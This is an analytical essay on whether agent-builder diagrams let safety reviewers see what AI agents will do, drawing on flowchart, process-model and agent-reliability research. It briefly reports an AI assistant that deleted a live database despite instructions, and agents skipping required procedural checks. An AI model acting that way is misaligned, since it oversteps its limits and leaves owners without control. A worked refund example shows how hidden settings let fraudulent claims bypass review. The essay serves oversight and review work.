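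Scanlan showed programming students an algorithm made of conditions and asked backward questions, meaning which states would trigger a given action. The students needed significantly less time and answered more accurately with flowcharts, for both simple and complex algorithms. According to the blog Modeling Languages, which reproduces his timing results, the advantage grew as the algorithms became more complex. Scanlan argued that flaws in earlier research may have hidden the flowchart's strengths, but he recommended combining graphics with text rather than bringing back the old charts.

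This is the most encouraging flowchart result for a safety reviewer because it concerns the right kind of question. But Ranger (1990), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Structured flowcharts outperform pseudocode'*, pointed out that none of the three test algorithms contained a loop. He thought Scanlan had tested a restricted part of real programs that is easier to isolate in a laboratory than in practice. The objection applies fairly strongly to agents, which work by repeating a loop, and much less to the refund workflow, which has no loop.

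Whitley, Novick and Fisher (2001) report the clearest result in favour of a visual programming language in *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming*. They randomly assigned 31 advanced computer science students, 15 to LabVIEW's diagrams and 16 to an equivalent text. The text was a written version of the same data-flow program, not ordinary program text. The students attended a 90-minute lecture on part of the language and then spent up to 90 minutes on nine problems.

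Three of these were tracing problems, or forward questions. Students received a program's input values and had to work out its outputs. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the students with diagrams took longer.

In the three parallelism problems, the researchers highlighted several operations, and the students had to state the order in which pairs of them could run. The diagram group was faster and more accurate. The match-mismatch hypothesis would predict this, because the order depends on which operation uses another's result, and a wire shows that directly. A reader of the text presumably has to find the same value in two places.

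For each of the three debugging problems, students received a written specification and a program with one error. The diagram group again found more of the answers and spent less time. Of the tasks in these experiments, debugging is probably the most similar to checking whether a workflow does what its owner wanted.

Whitley and colleagues call their results compelling evidence for LabVIEW's diagrams over an equivalent text. They used a text built to match the diagram, whereas Green, Petre and Bellamy compared LabVIEW with the kinds of conditional that programmers already read fluently. Which comparison is fairer depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to learn whether wires are a good way to show data flow should hold everything else constant, as Whitley and colleagues did. Someone choosing between a canvas and a short Python script needs to know how the canvas compares with Python,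 which the experiment doesn't show. The paper is also a one-page summary that gives the direction of each difference but not its size.

Blackwell and colleagues mention two more successes for visual languages, but both concern building programs rather than reading them. In Pandey and Burnett (1993), 73% of solutions to problems on matrices (tables of numbers) were completely correct in a visual language, against 53% and 40% in two text languages. Baroth and Hartsough (1995) reported that a team using LabVIEW got much further in three months than a team writing the same system in C, which they credited to better communication with customers. Those customers were scientists and engineers comfortable with circuit diagrams, and the comparison involved only one team per language.

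### People who don't program

Most of these participants were programmers or were training to become programmers. In *Block-based or graph-based?*, Ritschel, Holmes and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 113 people online who reported no experience of software development, robotics or visual programming. All the participants built tasks for a simulated robot that carries items between machines, using blocks that snap together, as in Scratch. One group also used blocks, arranged rather like an indented list, to define triggers, the combinations of signals that start a task. The other group defined triggers with a data-flow graph of boxes and lines.

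After two programming tasks, 110 of the participants looked at two complex triggers, one more deeply nested than the other, and chose the correct description of each from four options:

| Trigger | Correct with blocks | Correct with graphs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 58 | 34 of 52 |
| Second | 46 of 58 | 32 of 52 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Blocks users also completed the programming tasks more often, though the difference was significant only on the first task. One participant in the graph group complained of "random arrows", and another saw a hierarchy where there was none.

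When participants saw the other version, the blocks group judged the graphs easier to learn, read and write, and the graph group slightly preferred the graphs it already had. Ritschel and colleagues suggest that the graphs may have looked more attractive, and note that they had arranged the examples by hand to be easy to read. Both groups favored the graphs even though the graphs had led to more mistakes, so a person's statement that a canvas is clear is weak evidence that they have understood it.

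In *Adding Control-Flow to a Visual Data-Flow Representation*, Dearman, Cox and Fisher found a similar split among 26 computer science students. The students saw Prograph programs in four versions, one close to the standard diagram and three with added information about the order of execution. They rated the most detailed version among the most useful, but the researchers found a simpler one, which nested each procedure inside the one that called it, more effective. The students saw all four versions at once, so it is hard to say exactly how much each contributed.

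Ritschel and colleagues compared two visual notations, neither of which was ordinary text, so their result doesn't show that non-programmers should read code. Their graphs showed how signals combine into a condition, whereas the canvas of an agent builder mainly shows which step follows which. The hybrid group had to learn two notations in one session, although the final questions showed each trigger on its own. And 49 people left before finishing the tutorials, but nobody recorded why. Still, the sample is much larger than in the LabVIEW experiments and closer to the people vendors say they build agent builders for.

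Lehman (1989), in *An empirical comparison of textual and graphical data structure documentation*, offers some support for the vendors. He found that graphical documentation slightly helped less experienced maintainers of programs in the business language Cobol. Together with Kiper and colleagues' finding that diagrams slowed non-programmers less than programmers, this suggests that diagrams narrow the gap between novices and experts, but not that novices read diagrams better than well-presented text.

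### How far these results reach

The comparison that a researcher chose goes a long way towards explaining who won:

| Experiment | Readers | Diagram compared with | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Petre and Bellamy | 5 LabVIEW users | Familiar conditionals | Text |
| Kiper and colleagues, replication | 9 programmers | Familiar conditionals | Text |
| Boehm-Davis, debugging | 36 programmers | English and terse text | Diagram over English, level with terse text |
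| Scanlan | Students | Pseudocode | Diagram |
| Whitley and colleagues | 31 students | Data-flow text | Diagram, except in tracing |
| Ritschel and colleagues | 110 non-programmers | Blocks | Blocks |

No experiment in the table shows that diagrams are easier to understand in general. The results don't show that text is easier in general either, because Scanlan's and Whitley's students did better with diagrams on tasks that resemble a reviewer's. The match-mismatch hypothesis explains some of this variation, particularly for text, but not why people were slow to answer both kinds of question with LabVIEW's conditionals.

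The samples are small. Five people can show that a large difference exists among people like them, but not how widely it applies. Individuals also varied a great deal. In the replication, the standard deviation was 82 seconds for gates and 19 for the list by action, so some programmers were much faster than others at working with gates. Training may explain part of this variation, as Petre and Green's work on circuit designers suggests.

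The equipment was old as well. Green, Petre and Bellamy used a black-and-white monitor, and some of Curtis's participants read from paper. Modern screens show more, and modern editors can zoom, highlight a route or replay a run. Kiper and colleagues' highlighted wires show that such features can change a result substantially. But Ritschel and colleagues used current software, and their graphs still did worse.

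The programs' short length is a more serious problem. Most fitted on one screen, and even the 223-line program is small by professional standards. None contained a step like *classify*, whose outcome a reader cannot work out from the program.

Most of the researchers also measured how quickly people answered questions they were given, but a reviewer has to think of the questions. The debugging experiments avoid part of this problem because participants had to find the faults themselves. Still, they knew there were faults to find, and Curtis's programmers even knew which section contained them. Someone approving a refund workflow has no such hint and may stop looking once the diagram seems to make sense.

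## Under what conditions does a diagram stay readable as it grows?

Diagrams get harder to read as they grow, and programmers have argued for decades about how soon this becomes a problem. The best-known answer comes from the programmer L. Peter Deutsch, who objected that a visual program can have no more than 50 "visual primitives" (separate graphical elements, such as boxes) on the screen at once. According to an FAQ on the same page as Yourdon's article, Deutsch was commenting on a talk by Scott Kim and Warren Robinett about a visual machine language they had invented. He then asked, "How are you going to write an operating system?" Fred Lakin named the remark the Deutsch limit.

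Deutsch's limit is an aphorism. He gave no count or experiment to support the number, so it is best read as "not very many".

Screens with more pixels can show more of a diagram at once, but its labels may be too small to read. Suppose each box and the space around it take up 300 by 160 pixels. A high-definition monitor (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) then holds 36 boxes, and a 4K monitor, with twice as many pixels in each direction, holds 156. If the 4K monitor is no larger, each box looks half as wide and half as tall. Similarly, a reader who zooms out far enough to see 150 boxes can see the shape of the program but can't read the labels.

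Defenders of visual languages also doubt that text is any better, since a screen shows only about 50 lines of it. This is a fair point, but a line of text can hold more than a box can. The rule for paying a refund has three conditions and an action, which fit on one line but would take about four boxes on a canvas.

The best-supported reply comes from LabVIEW's defenders, who say that programmers can fold parts of a diagram into subflows. Burnett, Baker and colleagues (1995), in *Scaling Up Visual Programming Languages*, treat this as part of a wider difficulty they call the scaling-up problem. Visual languages appeal because they leave out much of the complexity of ordinary programming, but large programs often seem to need that complexity. Burnett and colleagues list limited screen space as one of the problem's nine parts, and thought that menus, icons and scrolling windows were not powerful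 enough to solve it.

Scrolling may be a particular problem for safety reviewers, given that Chattratichart and Kuljis found that people answered backward questions more slowly than forward ones in the study's longer diagrams.

### Properties that get worse with size

Thomas Green and Marian Petre, who ran the LabVIEW experiments, published a vocabulary in 1996 for describing what makes a notation hard to use. Its terms, called cognitive dimensions, are properties of a notation and its editor that affect how hard people have to think when they read or change a program. Ernst (2012), in *Usability Analysis of Visual Programming Environments*, a summary with the same title as Green and Petre's paper, attributes the framework's influence to designers being able to apply it without running user studies. As a result, most assessments made with it are expert judgements.

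Green and Petre applied the framework to LabVIEW and Prograph and thought both did well on closeness to the domain, meaning how directly a program's elements correspond to things its users already know. The refund system also does well on this, because *approval* and *refund* are words the shop's staff use every day. This advantage doesn't depend much on the diagram's size, but several of the other properties do.

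A hidden dependency is a link between two parts of a program that the notation does not show. Suppose a programmer changes *look up order* so that it returns amounts in cents, and updates *check amount* to match. *Refund* also takes its amount from *look up order* but still reads it as dollars, so a $40 refund becomes $4,000. No edge joins the two steps, and the canvas looks the same as before. A careful reviewer might think to check every step that uses the amount when there are seven boxes, but with 70 would need a search function or a long manual check. Ernst reports that Green and Petre found long-range data dependencies hard to track down in these visual languages, as they are in spreadsheets.

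Viscosity is the effort a small change takes. To measure it, Green and Petre timed the addition of new code to an existing program that calculated the path of a rocket:

| Language | Time for the change |
|---|---|
| LabVIEW | 508 seconds |
| Prograph | 194 seconds |
| Basic (text) | 63 seconds |

The change took about eight times as long in LabVIEW as in Basic, and about three times as long in Prograph. A similar edit to the refund system shows why. To put a fraud check before *refund*, the author has to redirect the two edges that enter *refund*, add an edge from the fraud check, and move boxes to make room. In the text version listed by action, the author adds one condition to one line.

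These timings come from one program, and they measure editing, which a reviewer may never do. They still matter for review because somebody has to fix the faults a reviewer finds. An author who needs eight minutes to make a change may also put off tidying the diagram, although Green and Petre's figures don't measure this. Current editors that rearrange boxes automatically should narrow the gap, but we can't tell by how much from timings of 1990s software.

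Secondary notation covers layout, grouping, colour and comments, which help the reader without affecting what the program does. A Pascal or Basic programmer gets much of this with little effort from blank lines and the order of statements. Green and Petre judged that the two visual languages gave little support for it, and one user told them they often spent "an hour or two just moving boxes and wires around" to make a program easier to understand later. Comments also take up space needed for the boxes. Burnett and colleagues describe how Prograph let users hide comments, while another visual language, Fabrik, displayed the comment for the item under the mouse pointer. Both methods save room, but a reviewer may miss a warning that appears only on request.

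Green and Petre's last relevant dimension is abstraction, the ability to group several steps and treat them as one. It saves space but can make dependencies harder to see. They presented the dimensions as trade-offs because improving one often makes another worse.

### Layout helps readers who know the conventions

Petre's *Why looking isn't always seeing* (1995) concludes that whether a representation is text or pictures matters less than how well it supports the conventions experts expect. Petre drew on observations of electronics designers reading circuit diagrams. Experienced designers place components that work together close to each other and draw familiar sub-circuits in familiar shapes, which other experts recognise at a glance. Novices reading the same diagrams often miss the grouping or see meaning in an accidental alignment.

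On the refund canvas, for example, a team might agree to put every step that spends money in a column on the right. A colleague who knows this can check that column first. A lawyer seeing the canvas for the first time won't know to look there, and might assume that a box just below *approval* needs an employee's consent even if no edge connects the two. Readers rely more on such cues to decide where to look as a diagram grows, so knowing the conventions probably becomes a bigger advantage.

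*Cognitive Questions in Software Visualisation* (Petre, Blackwell and Green, 1998) extends the argument to software-generated pictures of programs. It notes that even reading visual patterns in radiography or weather data takes considerable skill, although it relies on basic mechanisms of perception. Readers also need to know what a picture is for, what it leaves out and how it relates to other pictures of the same program. Experts in Petre's studies often refused other people's visualisation tools because learning all this would have taken too long. They preferred to build simple tools of their own, each for one particular problem.

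Petre and colleagues also imagine a system that turns a tangled visual program into structured text with meaningful names. They argue that this would count as a visualisation, because the benefit comes from a second representation with a different emphasis. Similarly, a reviewer of a large workflow might gain more from a list of every step that can spend money, with the conditions for each, than from a tidier diagram.

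### What researchers have measured in process models

Researchers have studied business process models, such as diagrams in BPMN, in much larger numbers than agent workflows. These models are useful evidence because they also consist of steps, branches and lines that show the order of work. Jan Mendling, Hajo Reijers and Wil van der Aalst turned the findings into *Seven process modeling guidelines* (2010):

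1. Use as few elements as possible.
2. Keep the number of lines at each element low.
3. Use one start and one end.
4. Make the model as structured as possible, so that every split has a matching join.
5. Avoid branches that can take any combination of their exits.
6. Label activities with a verb and an object, such as "check amount".
7. Divide a model that has more than 50 elements.

The limit of 50 elements in the last guideline comes from Mendling's analysis of about 2,000 models that organisations had drawn, and it matches Deutsch's number only by coincidence. In that analysis, models with more than 50 elements tended to have a greater than even chance of containing an error. Mendling, Sánchez-González and colleagues (2012) later looked for the values that best separated models with errors from those without, and Mendling's revised guidelines set the limit at 31 nodes.

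Both thresholds concern faults in the control flow, such as a deadlock, where a process waits for something that can never happen. Software found these faults, so the thresholds don't directly measure how well people read the models. A large model also has more places for a fault. If every element carried the same 1.4% chance of an error, a model with 50 elements would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one, even if its author found later elements no harder to place than earlier ones. The thresholds are therefore sensible warnings that a diagram of this size probably contains a fault, but they don't mark a point at which people stop understanding it.

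In *What makes process models understandable?* (2007), Mendling, Reijers and Jorge Cardoso asked 73 students questions about 12 models from practice, such as whether two tasks could happen at the same time or whether a task could repeat. Every model had 25 tasks, so the number of tasks could not explain the results. Students understood models less well when more lines met at each branching point, a problem that a limit on the number of boxes would not have caught. Students' training also affected how well they understood the models, which fits Petre's account of reading as a skill.

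Following the advice to use structured models can require duplicate boxes, as the refund system shows. Its *refund* box has two entrances, one directly from *check amount* and one from *approval*, so the splits and joins do not nest. The author could fix this by drawing *refund* twice, once for small amounts and once after an employee accepts, which would give eight boxes and ten edges. A reviewer who asks what can trigger a refund would then have to find both boxes, just as readers of the nested text had to find *refund* in two places. Marlon Dumas and colleagues found in a 2012 experiment that structured models were not always easier to understand, particularly when the restructuring added more branching points.

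### Crossings and bends

Helen Purchase tested the effect of layout alone in *Which aesthetic has the greatest effect on human understanding?* (1997). Participants saw different drawings of the same graph, made of dots and lines with no meaning attached, and answered questions such as how long the shortest route was between two dots. Purchase varied five features: line crossings, bends, symmetry, the angles between lines leaving the same dot, and how closely the drawing followed a grid.

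Purchase found that reducing line crossings improved people's performance by far the most. Fewer bends and more symmetry helped less, and the other two features had no significant effect. Colin Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002) then studied individual routes and found that people took longer when the route itself bent sharply or other lines crossed it. For a reviewer, a tangle in one corner of the canvas may therefore do little harm, while two crossings on the route into *refund* could matter a good deal.

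The programmers who complained about crossing wires in Kiper's LabVIEW experiment were describing the same problem. Highlighting the wires seems to have partly relieved it.

The refund system's nine edges fit on a canvas without crossing. Adding edges for data flow makes crossings harder to avoid. Seven boxes can have at most 15 connections between different pairs before some must cross, whatever the layout, and a diagram with an edge for every value each step uses would quickly approach that limit. Some builders leave data edges out to avoid the clutter, which turns those links into hidden dependencies.

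Purchase's results are a good guide to how well people can follow lines in a diagram, but reviewers also have to read labels and judge whether a route should exist, and her participants did neither.

### Few boxes can contain many routes

The size of a canvas can also be a poor guide to how much a reviewer has to check. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed a measure now called cyclomatic complexity. For a graph with one start and one end, it is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus two. The refund system has 9 edges and 7 nodes, so its complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. This is the number of independent routes, meaning the size of the smallest set of routes that can produce all the others through arithmetic on their edges. McCabe suggested a limit of about ten for each part of a program.

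In the refund system, the number of independent routes happens to equal the number of all routes. The two numbers separate quickly when branches follow one another. Suppose a workflow makes a series of yes/no decisions, such as whether to reply formally and whether to pay by card or store credit. Each decision leads to one of two boxes, and both lead on to the next decision. A single box ends the run. Every decision adds three boxes:

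| Decisions | Boxes | Independent routes | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 31 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 61 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

The workflow with ten decisions has 31 boxes and no crossing lines, and it fits on a high-definition screen. It would look tidy to almost anyone, but it contains about 1,000 routes, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours.

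If a workflow has ten two-way decisions and none affects another, as when the tone of a reply has no effect on a payment, a reviewer can check the 20 alternatives one at a time. If any decision might affect any other, there are 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 cases, and some faults appear only when three or more choices coincide. The amount of review work therefore depends on whether a value set at one step changes what happens at a later one, and a canvas that shows only control flow leaves out those links.

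### What a subflow gains and what it hides

Folding the ten-decision workflow into two subflows of five decisions each leaves only two boxes at the top level. Each subflow contains 32 routes, so a reviewer who can check them separately has 64 routes to read instead of 1,024.

That saving is valid only if the second subflow doesn't depend on which route the run took through the first. The reviewer needs a statement of what is true when the first subflow ends, like one of Goldstine and von Neumann's assertion boxes, and can then judge the second subflow on that assumption alone. Without that statement, all 1,024 combinations remain, even though they are hidden inside the folded boxes.

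Folding can also hide what a reviewer came to check. Suppose the shop puts *check amount*, *approval* and *refund* into a subflow called *handle refund*. The top level now has five boxes and two routes and is very easy to read, but it no longer shows that small refunds skip the employee. If the author had called the subflow *refund with approval*, a reader who didn't open it would probably think an employee approves every refund.

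By 1995, Burnett and colleagues considered the technical side of this problem solved, because visual languages let users define their own reusable procedures. They also describe earlier languages in which users had to write those procedures in a text language such as C. Diagrams in those languages stayed small because part of the program was written as text. A code node in an agent builder can also keep a diagram small by moving logic into text.

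In *Modularity in Process Models* (2008), Reijers and Mendling tested whether subflows help readers. They gave 28 consultants two large models from practice, each either divided into subprocesses or shown in full on one level. The division clearly helped only with the model that used subprocesses more heavily. It seemed to help most with questions about one part of the process, probably because readers can often answer these from a single subprocess. To answer a question about the whole process, they have to open several subprocesses and remember what was in each.

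Stefan Zugal and colleagues describe the same trade-off as one between abstraction and fragmentation. Folding removes detail that the reader doesn't need, but it also scatters information that the reader may have to put back together, as the LabVIEW user did by spreading screenshots across the floor. The rule that an employee must approve large refunds covers every route to *refund*, so safety reviewers should expect to do some of this work too.

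### Loops with a visible limit

A loop makes routes harder to count because a run can repeat it any number of times, and each number of repeats is a different route. One remedy is to draw the repeated steps once, inside a block that states the maximum number of repeats.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics. A language model called the author writes a proof, and another called the critic looks for gaps. The author can also consult a council of three models or a compute agent that runs mathematical software. The author then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats.

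The software library beneath ProofCouncil represents every system as a directed acyclic graph, in which edges have a direction and no route leads back to an earlier node. The graph can't contain a loop, but the library can unroll one by copying its steps once for each permitted round. ProofCouncil's later runs allowed up to 200 rounds. With one box each for the author, the critic, the three council members and the compute agent, the unrolled graph would need 1,200 boxes for these models alone. A bounded repeat block shows the six boxes once, and the computer still executes a finite graph.

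A reviewer can see from such a block that the steps cannot repeat forever, and how many times they can repeat at most. How useful that maximum is depends on its size. Schmitt and colleagues raised it from 10 rounds to 200 so that the system could effectively run until its 24-hour time limit, and from then on the time limit was a better guide to when a run would stop.

The block doesn't reduce the number of possible histories. In each round the author may call the council, the compute agent, both or neither. Over ten full rounds, those four options allow more than a million sequences. As with subflows, the reviewer can avoid checking every sequence only by finding something that stays true from one round to the next, whatever happened before.

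A workflow diagram can be hard to interpret when a model remembers earlier rounds, as ProofCouncil shows. Its critic kept its conversation history and normally started afresh every three rounds. On one problem in a public mathematics challenge, the critic with a history accepted the proof at seven points. A fresh critic rejected it every time, and human referees later judged the solution incomplete. Both critics had the same instructions and would be the same box in a diagram, but they behaved differently because of what one had already read. A single drawing of the round has no obvious place to show this. The designers therefore required a fresh critic's approval before the system returned a proof.

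Schmitt and colleagues state that repeat blocks are easier to read and edit than unrolled loops. This is hard to doubt when the unrolled loop has 1,200 boxes, but they report no test with readers. They also do not compare the block with a loop drawn in the usual way, as an edge back to an earlier box.

### The conditions and the evidence for them

| A diagram is more likely to stay readable if | Kind of support | Basis |
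|---|---|---|
| The reader can see all of it without scrolling | Measured, but the long and short programs also differed in other ways | Chattratichart and Kuljis |
| It has no more than about 30 to 50 boxes | Measured for faults that authors make, not for readers' understanding | Mendling and colleagues |
| Few lines meet at each branching point | Measured with students | Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso |
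| Few lines cross, especially on the routes that matter | Measured on graphs without labels | Purchase; Ware and colleagues |
| Its readers have training in the notation | Measured with students; observed among circuit designers | Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso; Petre |
| Its layout follows conventions that its readers know | Expert judgement, based on observation | Petre; Petre and colleagues |
| It has few hidden dependencies | Expert judgement | Green and Petre |
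| Small changes take little effort, so authors keep it tidy | Editing time measured on one program; the effect on tidiness is a guess | Ernst, on Green and Petre |
| Earlier decisions rarely affect later ones | Arithmetic | Route counts |
| Subflows match the questions that readers ask | Measured on two models, with a clear benefit in one | Reijers and Mendling |
| Loops appear once, with a stated limit | Expert judgement | Schmitt and colleagues |

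## Which parts of an agent's logic appear in the diagram?

A diagram can meet all these conditions and still leave out most of what determines an agent's behaviour. The table lists the layers of agent logic, from the graph down to the model, and shows where a reviewer can find each one in a typical builder.

| Layer | Visible on the canvas | Visible after a click | Not in the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
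| Graph | Boxes and lines | Contents of subflows | Routes that code chooses during a run |
| Conditions | That a branch exists | The test itself | The values it will receive |
| Node settings | Very little | Sources of values, retries, error handling | Passwords and access keys |
| Prompts | Usually nothing | The full text | How the model will apply it |
| Tools | Names of attached tools | Descriptions and inputs | Permissions in other systems |
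| Code nodes | A box with a label | The code | The outside services it calls |
| Stored memory | That a memory exists | Its type or identifier | Its contents during a given run |
| Model | A box with a label | The model's name and settings | Its learned behaviour |

### From the graph to the model

The canvas shows the graph best, but its lines don't all mean the same thing. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public n8n workflows and had to separate two kinds of connection to trace the order of the steps. They found 83,305 connections that lead from one step to the next and 20,728 that attach a model, memory, tool or something similar to an AI node. A line from *classify* to *look up order* means the lookup runs next, but a line between a tool and an agent means only that the agent may use the tool.

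The canvas shows that a condition exists, but usually not exactly what it tests. In OpenAI's Agent Builder, users write the test for an if/else or while node in a small expression language. A reviewer has to open a node named *check amount* to learn whether the limit is 50 or 500, and even a label such as "small refund?" could describe either limit.

Other node settings are even less visible. Tang and colleagues describe an email sorter that checks for new messages every 15 minutes, but the interval appears only in the workflow's file, not in its diagram. Settings for errors matter more. Across the 6,003 workflows, they counted 5,383 places where workflows provided for failure. Only 211 of these were separate boxes for stopping with an error or responding to one. Most of the rest were settings inside ordinary nodes that made them retry, carry on after an error, or pass something along even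 if they had no data. If *look up order* carries on after a failed search, *check amount* may receive an empty value such as JavaScript's null. Null counts as zero in this kind of comparison, so the run would continue to *refund* as if the amount were small.

A setting can also determine which refund an employee's approval releases. Camunda, which makes software for running BPMN diagrams, lets a run pause until a message arrives. Its *AI agent tool definitions* warns that if several runs are waiting for a message with the same name and matching key, the engine silently delivers the reply to one of them, and which one is unpredictable. If the shop collected approvals this way, an employee's "yes" to a $60 refund could release another customer's $600 refund.

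A reviewer can open a prompt with a click, and a lawyer can read it more easily than code. But the prompt doesn't determine what the agent does in cases it leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks and gave models prompts that stated only half of those for each task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a travel adviser's duty to warn about bad weather. Many refund rules are also conditional. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts listed more requirements. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow long prompts better.

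The model uses each tool's description to decide when to call it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to these descriptions made GPT-4.1 and a much smaller model use a tool up to ten times as often, even though the tool itself hadn't changed. Camunda takes the description from the documentation field of the tool's box, or uses the box's name if that field is empty. Labels and comments are normally secondary notation, which affects only the reader, but in Camunda, editing a comment or renaming a box may change which tool the model picks.

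A tool's permissions are often set outside the editor. The workflow files that Tang and colleagues studied leave out private credentials, so a reviewer can't tell whether the shop's payment account would allow a refund of $5,000. The diagram may also omit the list of tools. In Camunda, one box can connect to an outside server through MCP, a standard way of offering tools to a model, and the agent fetches the server's list of tools each time it starts. The server's owner could therefore add a tool without anyone changing the diagram.

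Reviewers can also open a code node with a click, but this doesn't help those who can't read code. One workflow in Tang and colleagues' study has a code node that cleans up a model's answer and puts its numbers into a standard form. If a similar node in the refund system read the European-style amount 1.200 (twelve hundred) as 1.2, it would turn a large refund into one far below the limit. Software can find some of these mistakes, but Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program.

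The canvas can show that an agent has stored memory but not what that memory contains. ProofCouncil's two critics, for example, would look the same in a diagram. The file search node in Agent Builder refers to a collection of documents by its identifier, so if someone replaces the refund policy in that collection, the model reads new rules while the diagram stays the same. OpenAI also lets authors define global variables, which any node can use without a line connecting it to the node that set them.

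Reviewers can't see the model's learned behaviour by clicking on any part of the diagram. The settings include the model's name, but even a new version of the same model can behave differently. When Yang and colleagues switched from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support when the prompt didn't ask for these things.

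The same version of an agent can also behave differently from run to run, and its box on the canvas doesn't show how consistent it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For one measure, they repeated a task and scored how consistent the results were. If the agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of the runs, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

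### Changing one setting in the refund system

Keep the refund system's seven boxes and nine edges, and suppose that *classify* returns the amount it finds in the customer's message along with its label. Until now, the condition in *check amount* has used the amount from the order record. Someone changes it to the amount from the message, perhaps because customers sometimes ask for only part of their money back:

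```
before:  look_up_order.amount <= 50
after:   classify.amount <= 50
```

A customer then writes, "The $480 coat arrived torn. I also paid $15 for delivery. Please refund the whole order." The model picks out $15. *Check amount* compares $15 with $50 and sends the run to *refund*, which still takes its amount from the order record. It pays $495 without any employee having seen the request.

The diagram, including its labels, is identical before and after the change. A reviewer who traces its four routes will still conclude that the shop never pays more than $50 without an employee's consent, but this is no longer true. A dishonest customer could collect the full $495 by claiming that the order had cost $5, even if the model made no mistake.

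Suppose the author also changes *refund* to use the amount from the message. The $50 rule holds again, since the system now pays the same amount it checks. But a customer who spent $10 can claim $49, because the system doesn't compare the claim with the order. To tell the three versions apart, a reviewer has to open both boxes and compare where each gets its amount.

Real products make this kind of change easy. n8n's *Use AI for parameters* describes a button next to the fields in the settings of an agent's tools. Clicking it lets the model fill in the value and overwrites whatever the author had entered. The field then shows a notice that the model supplies the value, but only people who open the settings see it. Camunda's equivalent is a function called fromAi(). According to Camunda's *AI agent functions*, it returns its input unchanged and only marks the value as AI-generated.

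A reviewer could search the workflow's file for these markers and list the values that a model supplies. That list might be more useful than the diagram. But it would miss the change to *check amount*, which needs no marker because it refers to an earlier step's output in the usual way.

Tang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a public workflow for tracking invoices. Software turns each invoice into text, and a model extracts the supplier and the amounts, which affect where the invoice goes next and what the workflow writes to a database. The workflow has several safeguards, including a search for duplicates and a human decision in ambiguous cases. But these mainly catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data, and they don't fully compare the extracted values with the original invoice. In 2,509 of the 6,003 workflows (41.8%), a model's output can reach an outside service through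 conditions, parsers or similar steps. Such intermediate steps are therefore common, but a reviewer learns little from seeing one in the diagram without knowing where its values come from.

### Redrawing the system as one agent

Suppose the single-agent version of the refund system now has only three tools: *look up order*, *refund* and *reply*. The prompt tells the agent to look up the order first, refund at most $50, and tell customers with larger claims that an employee will contact them. The canvas has five boxes (the incoming message, the agent and the tools) and four lines. The diagram is better than the original in size and layout, since it fits on a phone and none of its lines cross.

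The decisions are still there, but most of them have moved:

| Decision | Seven-box workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a refund request? | Model, with two possible exits | Model |
| Does the lookup come before the payment? | Edge | Prompt |
| Is the refund small enough to pay at once? | Condition | Prompt |
| When does the run end? | Last box | Model, or a limit on rounds |

Harrison Chase, the head of the agent-software company LangChain, argues that agents move logic out of the graph and into the prompt. The automation company UiPath tells people building workflows to use its agent node for steps that benefit from reasoning and a different node for a fixed branch.

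The seven-box workflow has four routes. If the agent can make up to five calls to its three tools, in any order and with repeats, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 possible sequences. In 179 of them, it pays a refund before looking up any order. Most of these sequences may be very unlikely with a good model and a clear prompt, but the diagram is the same for all 364, so a reviewer can't tell from it how unlikely they are.

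Written rules give some protection, but agents do break them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. *SOPBench* (2025), a test of whether agents follow standard procedures, checks the order of their actions as well as the outcome, because an agent might skip the required checks and still reach the right result by guessing. In the refund system, an agent might pay the right customer the right amount without looking up the order, and the shop wouldn't notice until a guess was wrong.

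### Can a better notation avoid the problem?

Builders could draw more of the logic, but the benefit is limited because any notation that can express every rule must either show a complicated rule in full or put part of it inside a box.

A diagram with only a few simple test boxes can represent only a small fraction of possible rules. Suppose a refund rule depends on five yes/no facts, such as whether the order exists, whether the amount is small and whether the customer has returned the goods. Five facts have 32 combinations, and the shop could pay or refuse in each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Now take diagrams with three test boxes and two outcome boxes, *pay* and *refuse*. Each test box can ask about any of the five facts, and each of its two exits can lead to any of the five boxes. That allows (5 × 5 × 5)³, or about two million, diagrams, which is fewer than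 one for every 2,000 rules. All the other rules need more boxes, or a box whose contents, such as code or a prompt, the diagram doesn't show.

An agent's logic can end up inside the diagram's boxes even when the developer wants to draw it. In the forum thread *Brittle flows or is it the visual paradigm?*, a Node-RED developer describes an agent that worked when one part of the program could call another directly. The developer says a version with ordinary wires needed "non-visual hacks" because a software package imposed its own sequence of states. A neat diagram may still be possible, and the developer invited others to find a solution with standard wiring.

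Defenders of visual builders can reply that a good abstraction is meant to hide detail. Nobody checks the database query inside *look up order* when reviewing the $50 rule. Real rules are also far from arbitrary. The shop's original rule fits in a few boxes because most combinations of facts lead to the same result.

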